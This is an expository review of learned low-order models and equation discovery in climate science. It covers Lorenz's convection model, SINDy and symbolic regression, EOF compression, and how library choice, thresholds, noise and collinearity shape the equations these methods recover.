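# Learned low-order models in Earth system science: explanation, physical plausibility and the limits of hand-chosen features

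## What is a learned low-order model of the Earth system?

A learned low-order model is a small set of equations that approximates a much larger system. "Low-order" means that the model has few variables, usually between two and about ten. "Learned" means that its form or its coefficients are fitted to data rather than derived from physical law. Earth scientists have fitted such models to El Niño, ocean eddies, cloud cover and the ice ages. Their main attraction is that a person can read the equations, which is hardly possible with the large computer models that climate science otherwise depends on.

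### The large models and what their grid leaves out

The large models are Earth system models. The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, defines these in its *Glossary* as models that couple the circulation of the atmosphere and ocean and include the carbon cycle, so that they can compute atmospheric carbon dioxide as they run. Many also include ice sheets, vegetation or atmospheric chemistry. They divide the air and sea into cells, typically about 100 kilometres wide, store one value per cell for each variable, such as temperature, wind or humidity, and step the physical equations forward in time.

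Most clouds, the updraughts of a storm and much of the turbulence that mixes the ocean are far smaller than a climate model's grid cell. Yet these processes move heat and water and change how much sunlight the planet reflects. Modellers therefore add closures, also known as parameterizations, which are formulas that estimate the average effect of the small processes in a cell from the quantities that the grid does carry. In *Machine Learning for Climate Physics and Simulations*, Lai, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why climate models need closures. Some processes, such as clouds, are too small for the grid, and others have no known equations, so a finer grid alone would not help with them.

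The cloud-cover scheme in ICON, a German climate model, shows what a closure looks like. It goes back to work by Sundqvist and co-workers in 1989, and Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, write it as

$$C = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\min\{RH, RH_{sat}\} - RH_{sat}}{RH_0 - RH_{sat}}}$$

Here $C$ is the cloudy fraction of the cell and $RH$ its relative humidity. The cell has no cloud below the threshold $RH_0$ and is overcast at $RH_{sat}$. The threshold varies with height, and the scheme has four tunable parameters. Grundner and colleagues object that it uses almost no information except relative humidity. This matters because the cloud fraction is a direct input to the model's calculation of sunlight and heat radiation. According to the IPCC, cloud feedbacks are the largest source of uncertainty in estimates of how much the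 planet warms for a given rise in carbon dioxide.

### Lorenz's three equations

The best-known low-order model in the field was built without machine learning. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz was interested in flows that never repeat themselves. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, Lorenz (1963) studied a fluid layer that is warmer at the bottom than at the top. If the temperature difference is small, heat conducts upward and the fluid stays still. Above a threshold, the fluid turns over in rolls. The full description is a pair of partial differential equations, one for the motion and one for the temperature, whose unknowns take a value at every point of the fluid.

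Barry Saltzman, another meteorologist, had already worked out how to shrink this problem. He wrote the motion and the temperature as sums of waves with fixed shapes, so that only the height of each wave changes with time. He put these sums into the equations and collected the terms belonging to each wave. The result is an endless list of ordinary differential equations, of which he kept a finite number. Lewis and Lakshmivarahan (2024), in *The Saltzman–Lorenz Exchange in 1961*, report that Saltzman's model had 52 wave heights and that he concentrated on a version with seven. When Lorenz visited him in 1961, Saltzman showed him one run that would not settle down. Lorenz noticed that four of the seven numbers soon became very small. The next morning he ran the other three on their own:

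$$\frac{dX}{dt} = \sigma (Y - X), \qquad \frac{dY}{dt} = rX - Y - XZ, \qquad \frac{dZ}{dt} = XY - bZ$$

$X$ is the strength of the overturning, $Y$ is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and $Z$ is the departure of the vertical temperature profile from a straight line. The constant $\sigma$ is the ratio of the fluid's viscosity to its thermal diffusivity, $r$ is the heating relative to the threshold for convection, and $b$ depends on the shape of the rolls. Lorenz derived the model by truncating the physical equations, so every term has a known origin. The term $\sigma Y$ represents buoyancy, $-\sigma X$ represents friction, and the products $XZ$ and $XY$ represent heat carried by the moving fluid. With $\sigma = 10$, $b = 8/3$ and $r = 28$, the overturning reverses direction at irregular intervals, and two runs that start from nearly identical states end up far apart.

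Deriving the model from the equations of convection did not make it accurate everywhere. Lorenz expected realistic results only when the heating was slightly above the threshold for convection, and he warned that the "extreme truncation" would make the model unrealistic when convection was strong. His irregular solution lies at 28 times the threshold. The discovery also depended on luck and on Saltzman's choice of 10 for $\sigma$, which is about right for water. With a value of 1, which suits air, the three equations would have cycled regularly, and Lorenz later thought that he would then have seen no reason to extract them.

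### Learning a small model from a record

The data-driven approach instead starts with a record of how $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ changed and looks for equations that could have produced it. Lai and colleagues use Lorenz's system to separate this task, equation discovery, from two easier ones. If the form of the equations is known, only the constants $\sigma$, $r$ and $b$ have to be estimated. If the constants are also known, the remaining task is to fill in missing values, such as an unobserved $Z$. Equation discovery has to recover both the terms and the constants from the record alone. An algorithm does this either by fitting a weighted sum of candidate terms and forcing most of the weights to zero, or by searching over whole formulas.

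Learning a low-order model from data is easier for Lorenz's system than for the real climate. A computer can generate a clean record of Lorenz's system of any length, and the record already contains the right three variables. The common methods need the rate of change of each variable as well as its value, and Lai and colleagues point out that for many climate problems such measurements are sparse and noisy, or do not exist. No one knows beforehand which few variables would be enough to model El Niño, or whether a small number would be enough at all.

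Learned low-order models come in two kinds, which do different jobs. The first kind models a whole phenomenon and runs by itself. The usual subject is the El Niño-Southern Oscillation (ENSO), the irregular warming and cooling of the tropical Pacific every two to seven years. Such a model has to generate El Niño events of the right size and frequency when left to run, and it should forecast some of them. *SciExam for ENSO* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, gave AI agents 35 years of Pacific observations and six hours to build a model with five variables: sea surface temperature in the central and in the eastern Pacific, the depth of the warm upper layer in the west, an ocean current and a wind. Six of the twelve agent systems produced a model that scored higher than a published one on the same tests.

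The second kind is a closure, which is useful only inside a larger model. In 2020 Zanna and Bolton learned a closure for ocean eddies by filtering a detailed simulation down to a coarse grid and searching for an equation that reproduces the effect of what the filter had removed. *Machine Learning Workflows in Climate Modeling* (2025) goes through this case step by step. Grundner and colleagues did much the same for clouds. They averaged simulations with a 2.47-kilometre grid onto cells of about 80 kilometres and searched for a formula for the cloudy fraction of each cell.

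A closure can match such reference data well and still cause errors in the model that uses it. Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2025) put their equation into ICON in a later paper, *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery*. At first the simulated radiation differed significantly from observations. After they retuned 24 parameters across the model, the cloud-cover error over the Southern Ocean was about 75 percent smaller than in the retuned standard version. Some of the overall improvement came from the tuning, which also improved ICON with its old cloud scheme, though by much less.

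### From a map to a few numbers

A model with three or five variables cannot take in a map of the Pacific, so somebody has to condense the map first. The standard tool is the empirical orthogonal function, or EOF, which statisticians know as principal component analysis. Suppose that a data set gives the departure of sea surface temperature from normal at 500 points, every month for 40 years. That makes 480 maps and 240,000 numbers. The method looks for one fixed map and one multiplier per month such that the fixed map, scaled up or down by the multiplier, comes as close as possible to all 480 real maps. It then finds a second fixed map for what is left over, and so on:

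$$T(s,t) \approx a_1(t)\,e_1(s) + a_2(t)\,e_2(s) + a_3(t)\,e_3(s)$$

The $e_k$ are the fixed maps (the EOFs), $s$ is the place, $t$ is the month, and the $a_k$ are the monthly multipliers. The maps are eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix. Three maps with their multipliers take up 2,940 numbers. If they capture most of the variation, a low-order model only has to describe how $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ change from month to month. The approach is older than computers. According to Lai and colleagues, Gilbert Walker had a staff of clerks in India do the calculation by hand, and in 1928 he identified the pattern now called ENSO.

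The method picks the maps that account for the most variance, a statistical criterion that doesn't guarantee that each map corresponds to one physical process. Lai and colleagues list this lack of dynamical meaning as a major limitation, along with the method's linearity. Autoencoders, a type of neural network, can compress data nonlinearly, but it is even harder to say what their compressed numbers represent. Researchers can instead average over regions that they already think are important, as in the five-variable ENSO models. These variables have plain names, but the choice of regions rests on existing theory.

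A feature is any quantity that people compute from the data and offer to the learning algorithm as a possible input, such as a multiplier from an EOF or an average over a region. Grundner and colleagues listed 24 features for their cloud equation. Seven describe the air in the cell: wind speed, specific humidity (the mass of vapour in the air), cloud water, cloud ice, temperature, pressure and relative humidity. Fourteen more are the first and second vertical derivatives of those seven, and the last three are height, land fraction and surface pressure. Relative humidity adds no information, because they calculate it from pressure, specific humidity and temperature, which are already on the list, but it combines them in a convenient form that meteorologists know to be important for clouds. A hand-chosen feature like this brings existing knowledge into the fit before the algorithm has seen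 any data.

The same features can go into a neural network or a written equation. A neural network multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up, passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function and repeats this over several layers. With enough weights it can approximate almost any relationship, so nobody has to guess the form of the relationship in advance, but the individual weights can't be interpreted on their own. A written equation has few enough parts for a person to follow. The cloud equation has 11 fitted parameters and accounts for about 94 percent of the variance in cloud cover ($R^2 = 0.94$), which Grundner and colleagues describe as comparable to their neural networks. Authors disagree about what makes a model "interpretable", but a reader can at least check on paper what an equation this short gives when the air contains no cloud water, or whether it can give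 more than 100 percent cloud cover.

### The case for learning equations

Huntingford, Nicoll and colleagues (2025), in *Potential for equation discovery with AI in the climate sciences*, make the fullest argument for preferring equations. Most machine learning, they say, is statistical, and a model that has learned the statistics of a data set only emulates that data set, even if its developers held back some of the data for testing. Climate projections may involve greenhouse gas concentrations far beyond any in the record, where an emulator may fail. Equations have variables and parameters that scientists can connect with processes, so experts can judge whether each one is reasonable and whether to trust the whole under new conditions. A newly found equation can also go directly into the code of an Earth system model, which itself consists of discretized equations.

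They propose three uses:

- **Convection.** Algorithms would take simulations fine enough to contain individual storms and derive equations for their combined effect on a 100-kilometre cell.
- **Carbon on land.** The basic equations for photosynthesis and respiration exist, but their parameters vary from one patch of vegetation to the next. Measurements from towers that record the exchange of carbon dioxide, together with satellite images, would yield parameters valid for a whole cell and perhaps some missing terms.
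- **Ocean circulation.** The local equations are well understood, and the aim is a handful of fast equations for the behaviour of a whole basin, with ENSO as the example. Researchers could run them under many emission scenarios and look for tipping points.

The first two proposals are closures, and the third is a model of a whole phenomenon, ENSO. The plan is to compare the algorithm's output with a hand-built model by Timmermann and co-workers (2003), which produces regular cycles or chaos depending on how strongly currents carry heat along the equator. The output might be simpler than that model, confirm it, or provide a new description of ENSO.

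The article is a perspective that offers proposals but no new fits. Huntingford and colleagues caution that equation discovery "does not automatically guarantee good performance for new forcing regimes", and they concede that some statistical methods have shown a degree of skill under new forcing. The remaining advantage of an equation is that experts can examine it, which depends on their being able to tell a sound term from an accidental one. Lai and colleagues observe that physics-based models also lack data from the future, and that people trust those models more because they expect the fundamental laws of physics to keep holding. A fitted formula earns the same trust only if its terms express such laws. Emulators and equations also overlap more than the argument suggests, since the IPCC's definition of an emulator covers "one-or-few-line climate models" as well as neural networks.

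Lorenz plotted the height of each peak of $Z$ against that of the next and found that each height almost exactly determines the one after it. He remarked that an investigator who did not know the governing equations could build a forecasting scheme from such plots. The scheme would work, within limits, but the investigator would still know nothing about convection. The ENSO models built by AI agents are a harder case because they consist of physical variables and readable terms. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the nine best to their essential parts, some were compatible with one explanation of why El Niño tends to be stronger than La Niña, and the rest with a rival explanation. Both groups fit the same observations well. For every model of this type, we therefore have to ask what a good fit teaches us about the Earth.

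## How does an algorithm turn data into an equation?

Sparse regression fits a weighted sum of terms from a list that a person wrote beforehand, while symbolic regression searches over whole formulas. *The Machine Learning Approach to Moment Closure Relations for Plasma* (2025), a review, divides the field of equation discovery into these two approaches. The steps of each method matter because a term can be missing from a learned model of El Niño or of clouds for reasons unrelated to the climate.

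### Sparse regression step by step

The most widely used form of sparse regression is SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, introduced it on the assumption that only a few terms matter in the equations of most physical systems. One of their test cases is an oscillator with two variables:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -0.1x^3 + 2y^3, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -2x^3 - 0.1y^3$$

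The terms with a 2 drive $x$ and $y$ around a cycle. The terms with 0.1 act like friction, so the cycle slowly shrinks. PySINDy's *Original Paper*, a notebook that documents a Python package for the method, gives the settings of a complete run:

1. Measure the variables. A computer solves the equations from the starting point $x = 2$, $y = 0$ and stores both values every 0.01 time units up to time 25. This gives a matrix $X$ with 2,500 rows and two columns, and SINDy receives nothing else.
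2. Estimate the rates of change. The simplest way is to subtract neighbouring values and divide by the time between them. The results form a second matrix, $\dot{X}$, of the same shape.
3. Build the library, the list of candidate terms. Here it contains every product of $x$ and $y$ up to degree five: $1, x, y, x^2, xy, y^2$ and so on to $y^5$, 21 terms in all. Each term is a column of the library matrix $\Theta(X)$ and each moment is a row. In the first row the column for $x^3$ contains 8, the column for $x^5$ contains 32, and every column that involves $y$ contains 0.
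4. Solve a least-squares fit, which finds the weights that bring the library as close as possible to the measured rates of change:

$$\dot{X} = \Theta(X)\,\Xi$$

5. Delete the small weights. The matrix $\Xi$ has 42 of them, one for each term in each of the two equations, and a plain fit generally leaves all of them different from zero. SINDy sets every weight smaller than 0.05 in absolute value to zero.
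6. Refit with the terms that are left. Their weights change, because the deleted terms had accounted for part of the signal.
7. Repeat the deleting and refitting until no more terms drop out.

Four of the 42 weights survive, and they are the right four:

| Weight | True value | Brunton and colleagues | PySINDy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^3$ in $dx/dt$ | −0.1 | −0.0996 | −0.100 |
| $y^3$ in $dx/dt$ | 2 | 1.9970 | 1.999 |
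| $x^3$ in $dy/dt$ | −2 | −1.9994 | −1.999 |
| $y^3$ in $dy/dt$ | −0.1 | −0.0979 | −0.100 |

Brunton and colleagues then tried Lorenz's three convection equations, using a record of 100,000 points in time. Polynomials up to degree five in three variables gave 56 candidate terms for each equation, or 168 weights in all. SINDy kept exactly the seven terms that Lorenz had derived, with weights within 0.03 percent of the true ones. Because the system is chaotic, even errors this small eventually make a simulated run drift away from the original, but the learned equations still trace out the same overall pattern of motion.

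Their last large example is closer to climate science, where the record is a series of maps. They simulated the flow behind a cylinder and reduced the 292,500 numbers for each moment to three: the multipliers of the two strongest patterns, found with the same mathematics as EOFs, and a measure of how far the average flow has shifted. The physical equations of a fluid contain products of two variables but no cubic terms. SINDy's model was also quadratic when the data included the period in which the flow was still settling into its regular rhythm. Without data from that period, SINDy returned a two-variable model with cubic terms, which describes the settled rhythm correctly but not how the flow reaches it.

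### Pruning by uncertainty

SINDy deletes terms with small weights, but the size of a weight depends on the units of the data. Recording both variables of the oscillator in units ten times smaller would make every value ten times larger and shrink the cubic weights a hundredfold, to 0.001 and 0.02. A threshold of 0.05 would then delete the entire model. This matters for climate data, where pressure is around 100,000 pascals and specific humidity around 0.01. *Learning Closed-form Equations for Subgrid-scale Closures from High-fidelity Data* (2023), a study of turbulence, calls it essential to rescale every library column to a mean of zero and a variance of one before the fit.

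The same study also prunes terms with the relevance vector machine, a Bayesian method that describes each weight by a bell curve of plausible values instead of a single number. The curve is centred on zero before the fit. The data then shift and narrow it, and its final width is the weight's uncertainty. The algorithm removes every term whose uncertainty exceeds a chosen limit and fits again, until no remaining term exceeds it. It can therefore keep a term with a small weight and remove one with a large weight, depending on how precisely the data determine each.

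The review *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) notes that Zanna and Bolton used the relevance vector machine for their ocean closure. The method needs little data. In the turbulence study, it chose among 546 candidate terms for the momentum flux, and one snapshot of the flow gave practically the same result as 100, though each snapshot covers at least a thousand grid points.

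The evidence on the relevance vector machine's reliability is mixed. *Discovery of interpretable structural model errors* (2021) reports that it is less sensitive to noise than the older LASSO method, which adds a penalty for large weights to the fit. *On spike-and-slab priors for Bayesian equation discovery of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2020) compared it with methods that give each term an explicit probability of being exactly zero. The relevance vector machine was orders of magnitude faster, but it kept many terms that did not belong in the equation. In two cases with friction, it was also more likely to include all the terms that did belong, while the other methods sometimes dropped one. A spurious term is a serious error for someone who wants to interpret the equation physically, because nothing in the output marks it as spurious.

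### Searching over whole formulas

Both methods can only fit numbers that multiply fixed terms. In the cloud scheme of the ICON model, for example, the humidity $RH_{sat}$ at which the sky is overcast is inside a square root, so neither method can fit it as a weight. Symbolic regression can place constants anywhere in a formula because it also builds the formula.

The usual technique is genetic programming, which improves a population of formulas by random changes and selection. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, a widely used genetic programming tool that represents each formula as a tree, with operations at the branching points and variables or constants at the ends. The formula $3.2 + x$ has three nodes: the plus sign, the number and the variable.

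By default, PySR starts with 40 separate populations of 1,000 small random formulas. It draws 12 formulas at random from a population and usually picks the one with the best score. It copies this winner and randomly changes the copy, for example by altering a constant, replacing addition with multiplication, inserting a node or replacing a whole branch. About once in a hundred steps, it instead exchanges branches between two winners. The new formula replaces the oldest one in the population, not the worst, which keeps the search from settling too early on one type of formula. After many such steps, PySR simplifies the formulas algebraically and adjusts their constants with a standard optimizer. It does not simplify after every step because some good formulas can only be reached through redundant ones. For example, $x \cdot x - x \cdot x$ equals zero, but a single change turns it into $x \cdot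 x - x \cdot y$.

Brunton and colleagues object that symbolic regression takes a lot of computation, works poorly on large systems and overfits unless the user limits complexity. The user also still decides which variables and operations PySR may combine, so the search is not completely open.

### Choosing how long the equation should be

Both methods produce several equations. SINDy gives a different one for each threshold, and PySR returns the most accurate formula it has found at each level of complexity. The user has to choose one, normally with the help of the accuracy-complexity curve, a plot of error against complexity. *ASP-Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025) defines the formulas on this curve, also called the Pareto frontier, as those for which no other candidate is both simpler and more accurate.

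SINDy measures complexity by the number of terms, so the first equation of the oscillator has a complexity of two. PySR counts nodes, so the same equation written out as products has a complexity of 15. Cranmer lets users change how PySR counts complexity, on the grounds that a function that looks simple to a particle physicist may look very strange to a fluid dynamicist.

Suppose that a search returns these four formulas:

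| Nodes | Error | Gain per added node |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 1.96 |
| 9 | 0.009 | 0.05 |

The last column is the drop in the logarithm of the error per added node, which is the steepness of the curve. *Automated discovery of interpretable gravitational-wave population models* (2022) uses this score and calls it a heuristic. The error falls steeply up to seven nodes and hardly at all afterwards. Most users would choose the seven-node formula, at this bend or "elbow".

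The reasoning is that leaving out a term that belongs to the process causes a large error. Once the formula includes all such terms, the remaining error is mostly noise, and further terms only fit chance features of that particular record. Brunton and colleagues recommend holding back some data as a check, because a formula that has fitted noise should do worse on the held-back data. But the argument only works if the process has a few strong terms. If twenty weak influences act together, the error curve may bend gently and have no elbow.

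Even a clear curve can leave researchers a choice of formula. In the turbulence study, the correlation between formula and data jumped to above 0.8 or 0.9 with the first one or two terms, then crept towards 1 while the number of terms grew exponentially. Several of the curves had two bends. For the momentum flux in one type of flow, the researchers chose the second bend, with two terms, because the result was stable beyond it. For the heat flux in another, they chose the first because only that bend appeared in all three simulations. Both choices are sensible, but they rest on comparing several simulations, and for El Niño there is only one observed Pacific. In the gravitational-wave study, the researchers divided the curve into three ranges of complexity and took the best-scoring formula from each, so the result depended on where the ranges began and ended.

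Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences*, favour the minimum description length rule, which selects the formula that takes the least information to write down together with its remaining errors. This removes the need to find a bend by eye. They also caution that a formula that fits the data well may still behave badly outside the range of the data or be physically implausible.

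### Noise, small terms and badly fitted constants

The procedure's first weak point is its estimate of the rates of change. A common method subtracts the value one step earlier from the value one step later and divides by twice the time step $h$. If each reading has an independent random error of typical size $s$, the rate of change has an error of about $s/(\sqrt{2}\,h)$. For the oscillator, with $h = 0.01$, that is about 71 times the error of the readings. Sampling twice as often doubles this error, but sampling less often blurs fast changes.

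Brunton and colleagues report that SINDy found the right Lorenz equations at "surprisingly large noise values". They added the noise directly to the rates of change, which is a milder test than it sounds, because at their time step of 0.001, errors of size 1 in the rates correspond to errors of only about 0.0014 in readings that swing over several tens of units. When the noise became too strong, the list of terms went wrong before the weights became very inaccurate, so plausible weights don't show that the terms are correct. Real measurements also contain effects that no one intended to study. In *Discovery of Physics from Data* (de Silva, Higdon and colleagues, 2019), for example, air drag and noise obscured the law of gravity for falling balls.

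One remedy, used by Brunton and colleagues, is to smooth the rates of change before the fit. Another is to learn a rule that gives the next value directly from the present one, which requires no rates of change. Golden (2024), in *Scalable Sparse Regression for Model Discovery*, recommends the weak form, which averages every term of the equation over a window of time or space instead of evaluating it at single points. Integration by parts then moves the derivative from the noisy data to a smooth weighting function that is known exactly. A further remedy, suggested in the PySINDy tutorials, is to collect more runs of the system. This is easy in a simulation, but 35 years of monthly observations of the Pacific provide only 420 rows, compared with 100,000 in the Lorenz test.

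The second weak point is the threshold. The friction terms of the oscillator have weights of 0.1, so the threshold of 0.05 keeps them. A threshold of 0.15 would delete them and leave $dx/dt = 2y^3$ and $dy/dt = -2x^3$. In this reduced system $x^4 + y^4$ never changes, so the oscillation never weakens, while the real one dies away. Golden warns that thresholding can discard such small dissipation terms, which are important for understanding the dynamics. An alternative is to remove terms one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal increases the error least. Golden reports that this kind of search, applied to simulated three-dimensional turbulence, correctly identified a viscous term with a weight of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. The computation required grows with the fourth power of the number of candidate terms, and Golden contributes a faster version.

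A third weakness of symbolic regression is that it often fits constants poorly. In sparse regression the weights multiply fixed terms, so least squares finds the best values directly. In a formula such as $\sin(ax + b)$, the error has many valleys as $a$ changes. An optimizer that moves downhill from one starting guess often stops in the wrong valley, and the search then rejects a correct formula because its constants were poor. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Good Equations Get Bad Scores*, measured how often this happens on 129 constructed problems from chemistry, biology, physics and materials science, using a system in which a language model proposes the formulas. On average, 22 percent of the rejected formulas would have beaten the one the search kept if their constants had been refitted carefully. In the worst run, 66 percent would have.

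Wang and colleagues also built a better fitting routine. It solves directly for the constants that only multiply something and searches for the rest from starting points that produce very different curves. They tested it on 200 formulas that had improved earlier searches, counting a miss when a routine's error was far above the lowest that any tested routine achieved. The usual optimizer missed 70 percent of the formulas with one starting point and 54.5 percent with several, while the new routine missed 9.5 percent. With the new routine, PySR found exactly the right form in 29 percent of biology problems, up from 13 percent, and in 2 percent of physics problems, up from 0. It still did not find the right form in most problems, with half an hour of computing time for each, so bad constants explain only part of the failures.

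## What do people decide before the fit, and how does that limit the result?

An algorithm can fit every constant perfectly and still return the wrong law, because people settle much of the result before the fit. They choose the variables, the coordinates that describe them, the smoothing of the record, the library, the loss (the measure of error that the fit minimizes) and the threshold, and each choice excludes some equations.

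### Six choices and what they exclude

The choice of variables usually rules out more possible models than any other decision made before the fit. Suppose someone measures only $X$, the strength of the overturning, in Lorenz's convection model. Its rate of change is $10(Y - X)$, which also depends on the unmeasured variable $Y$. When $X$ is 5, the rate is 50 if $Y = 10$ and −30 if $Y = 2$, so $X$ can be either rising or falling. No formula in $X$ alone can give both rates, however many candidate terms the library contains. A record of Pacific surface temperature has the same problem, since a temperature one degree above normal can occur while an El Niño is growing or fading.

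The coordinates matter even when no information is missing. The cubic oscillator that Brunton and colleagues used as a test has two terms in each equation. Replace $x$ and $y$ by their sum $u = x + y$ and their difference $v = x - y$, and the equation for $u$ becomes

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -0.025\,u^3 - 1.5\,u^2 v - 0.075\,u v^2 - 0.5\,v^3$$

The number of terms has doubled, and the threshold of 0.05 that worked before now removes a correct term. EOFs are mixtures of this kind, because each multiplier is a weighted sum of readings from the whole map. A law that has few terms when written in winds and temperatures may therefore have many when written in EOF multipliers, and a sparse fit would then miss some of them.

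Smoothing replaces each stretch of the record with a smooth curve, which removes processes shorter than the stretch. Monthly averaging has the same effect, so a fit to monthly Pacific data cannot include bursts of westerly wind that last a week or two as a separate process.

Sparse regression can only find formulas that are sums of terms in its library. *ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for equation-discovery algorithms, describes this limit as part of the method's design. Including every conceivable term is impractical. For a magnetized fluid, Golden counts about 10,000 possible terms with up to five symbols alone, where each symbol is one of eight fields, such as density or pressure, or a derivative in space or time.

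The loss determines which errors count. Most fits minimize squared errors, so a few large events have more influence than many small ones. Someone who fits a turbulence closure can choose between matching the small-scale forces at each point and matching the energy they transfer, and the two choices can favour different terms.

The threshold determines how many terms the equation has, and people often adjust it until that number looks right. *Cheap2Rich* (2026), a study of rotating detonation engines, started with a threshold of 0.001 and raised it until the equation had between two and eight terms. This procedure could not produce an equation with ten terms, whatever the data.

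### A term that no one offered

A missing library term is hard to notice because the fit can still look excellent. Take the law

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\sin x$$

which describes a pendulum in thick syrup, with $x$ as its angle from the vertical in radians. The pendulum slides back to its lowest point without swinging past it. Suppose that the record contains only angles up to 0.5, about 29 degrees, and that the library contains only powers of $x$. The fit then gives approximately

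$$\frac{dx}{dt} \approx -x + \frac{x^3}{6}$$

which is the beginning of the power series for the sine. At $x = 0.5$ the fitted rate is 0.4792 in size and the true rate 0.4794. The next term in the series, $x^5/120$, is at most 0.0003 in this range. If the measured rates have errors of about 0.001, that term is lost in the noise and the accuracy-complexity curve bends at two terms, exactly where a user would hope to see it bend. Held-back data from the same range would confirm the formula.

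At $x = 3$ the pendulum is almost upright and the true rate is −0.14, so the pendulum slowly begins to fall back. The fitted rate is +1.5, in the wrong direction and ten times too large. The fitted equation sends $x$ to infinity from any starting angle above about 2.45. Adding a fifth-power term would change the rate at $x = 3$ to −0.53, which at least has the right sign, but at $x = 5$ the longer formula gives −10.2 where the true rate is +0.96. Adding more powers changes where the formula fails but doesn't prevent the failure, and a climate warmer than any in the record may lie beyond that point.

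The output does not show that the library lacked a sine. A clear pattern in the residuals, the part of the data that the formula does not account for, suggests that something is missing. In this case the pattern is smaller than the noise, and even if it were visible, researchers could not tell from it which term to add.

Tests on known systems tend to hide how much the result depends on the candidate terms people choose beforehand. In *Fast and principled equation discovery from chaos to climate*, Zhang, Li and Carvalho (2026) tested their method, Bayesian-ARGOS, on seven chaotic systems. They used a library of 56 polynomial terms for six of them. For the seventh, the Thomas system, they added sines and cosines, for a total of 62 terms, because its equations contain such functions. No one can make that adjustment for a system whose equations are unknown. They acknowledge that the terms in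 the library limit the accuracy of any library-based method, so knowledge of the field remains indispensable.

In biology, too, a badly built library can reproduce one experiment but fail to give meaningful parameters or predict a new experiment, according to *Observable-Reduction-Guided Sparse Regression for Partially Observed Active-Quiescent Systems* (2026). The paper recommends deriving the library from the quantity that the experiment can observe.

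### Terms that stand in for one another

A library can contain the right term and still lead to the wrong equation if other terms behave almost identically in the data. Suppose $x$ stays between 0.9 and 1.1. In that range $x^2$ and $2x - 1$ differ by at most 0.01, so a fit to noisy data cannot determine whether the law is $dx/dt = x^2$ or $dx/dt = 2x - 1$. At $x = 2$, however, the first gives 4 and the second gives 3. Statisticians call this similarity between terms collinearity. Golden points out that the answer is no longer unique when one term is an exact combination of others. LASSO, the penalty method mentioned earlier, tends to pick one term at random from each group of similar ones, as Kulkarni (2018) notes in *Sparse Regression and Adaptive Feature Generation for the Discovery of Dynamical Systems*.

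Feng, Mangan and Jayadharan (2026), in *Ill-Conditioning in Dictionary-Based Dynamic-Equation Learning*, show how far wrong the result can go. They simulated one prey species, $x_1$, and two predators, $x_2$ and $x_3$, without adding any noise, and gave SINDy all polynomial terms up to degree three. For the first predator, the true equation and SINDy's were

$$\frac{dx_2}{dt} = -0.1x_2 + 0.1x_1x_2 \qquad \text{(true)}$$

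$$\frac{dx_2}{dt} = x_3\left(0.015x_1^2 + 0.031x_1 - 0.02x_1x_2 - 0.023\right) \qquad \text{(SINDy)}$$

In the true equation, the predator dies off at a steady rate and reproduces when there is prey. SINDy's equation has neither of these terms, and every term it does have is multiplied by $x_3$, the other predator. Taken literally, this means the first predator would neither starve nor reproduce if the second one vanished. Someone who did not know the true equation could easily interpret this as competition between the two species.

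Feng and colleagues found that whenever a true term was missing, the terms that replaced it correlated strongly with it. They measured the problem with the condition number, which indicates how much small errors in the data can be amplified in the weights. It was about 3,000 for the terms involved in the mistake above and about a million for the whole library. According to *Information theory and discriminative sampling for model discovery* (2025), the probability of selecting a false term rises in proportion to the condition number and to the noise, and SINDy's thresholding may delete the true term while keeping the false one.

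Removing similar terms from the library is a poor remedy, because each may represent a different mechanism. Rewriting the library in orthogonal polynomials did not reliably help either, because these are uncorrelated only when the data have a particular distribution, which real trajectories rarely have. SINDy recovered both main test systems exactly when the data came from many short simulations started from widely spread states and the polynomials were matched to that spread. Climate scientists can choose the starting states of a simulation, but not those of the real Pacific.

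### When more data made the answer worse

Zhang, Li and Carvalho designed Bayesian-ARGOS to guard more carefully against such mistakes. It first cuts the library down with penalized regressions, then computes a 90 percent range of plausible weights for each remaining term and keeps only the terms whose range excludes zero. The researchers ran 100 trials from random starting points for each combination of record length and noise level, and counted a trial as a success only if every equation contained exactly the right terms.

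Bayesian-ARGOS met the reliability standard, usually 80 successes in 100, with fewer observations than SINDy in all seven systems, and it tolerated more noise in six. SINDy ran with a fixed threshold of 0.1, so the comparison depends on that setting as well as the method. At a noise level of about 0.4 percent, three systems needed 250 to 500 observations and the most demanding needed about 5,000. By that standard, 420 months of Pacific data would be enough only for the easiest systems, and only with nearly perfect measurements.

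In most cases longer and cleaner records gave better results, as one would expect. In a few they gave worse ones:

| System | When success fell | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Aizawa | More than about 4,000 observations | Collinear terms |
| Dadras | More than about 40,000 observations | Observations with excessive influence |
| Aizawa | Noise below about 0.14 percent | Errors that vary with the state of the system |
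| Rössler, Sprott | No noise at all | Errors that vary with the state of the system |

In the first case, the clue was the variance inflation factor, which measures how much less certain a weight becomes because other terms can reproduce its term's effect. Statisticians usually worry when it exceeds 10. For the Aizawa system's third equation it was several orders of magnitude higher, and it rose another tenfold as the record grew from about 2,500 observations to 100,000. A chaotic system soon settles onto a thin region of its possible states, where some candidate terms are almost interchangeable, and further observations only sample that region more densely.

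For the Dadras system, a check of how much each observation affects the result found no overly influential observations among 10,000 but many among 100,000. The fit also added a constant that did not belong in the equation.

Clean data cause harm for a different reason. The regression assumes that errors are random and equally large everywhere. Without noise, the remaining errors are systematic, probably left by the smoothing and the estimated rates of change, and the algorithm fits them as if they were signal. This added a spurious constant to a Rössler equation. Performance recovered with only about 0.1 percent noise.

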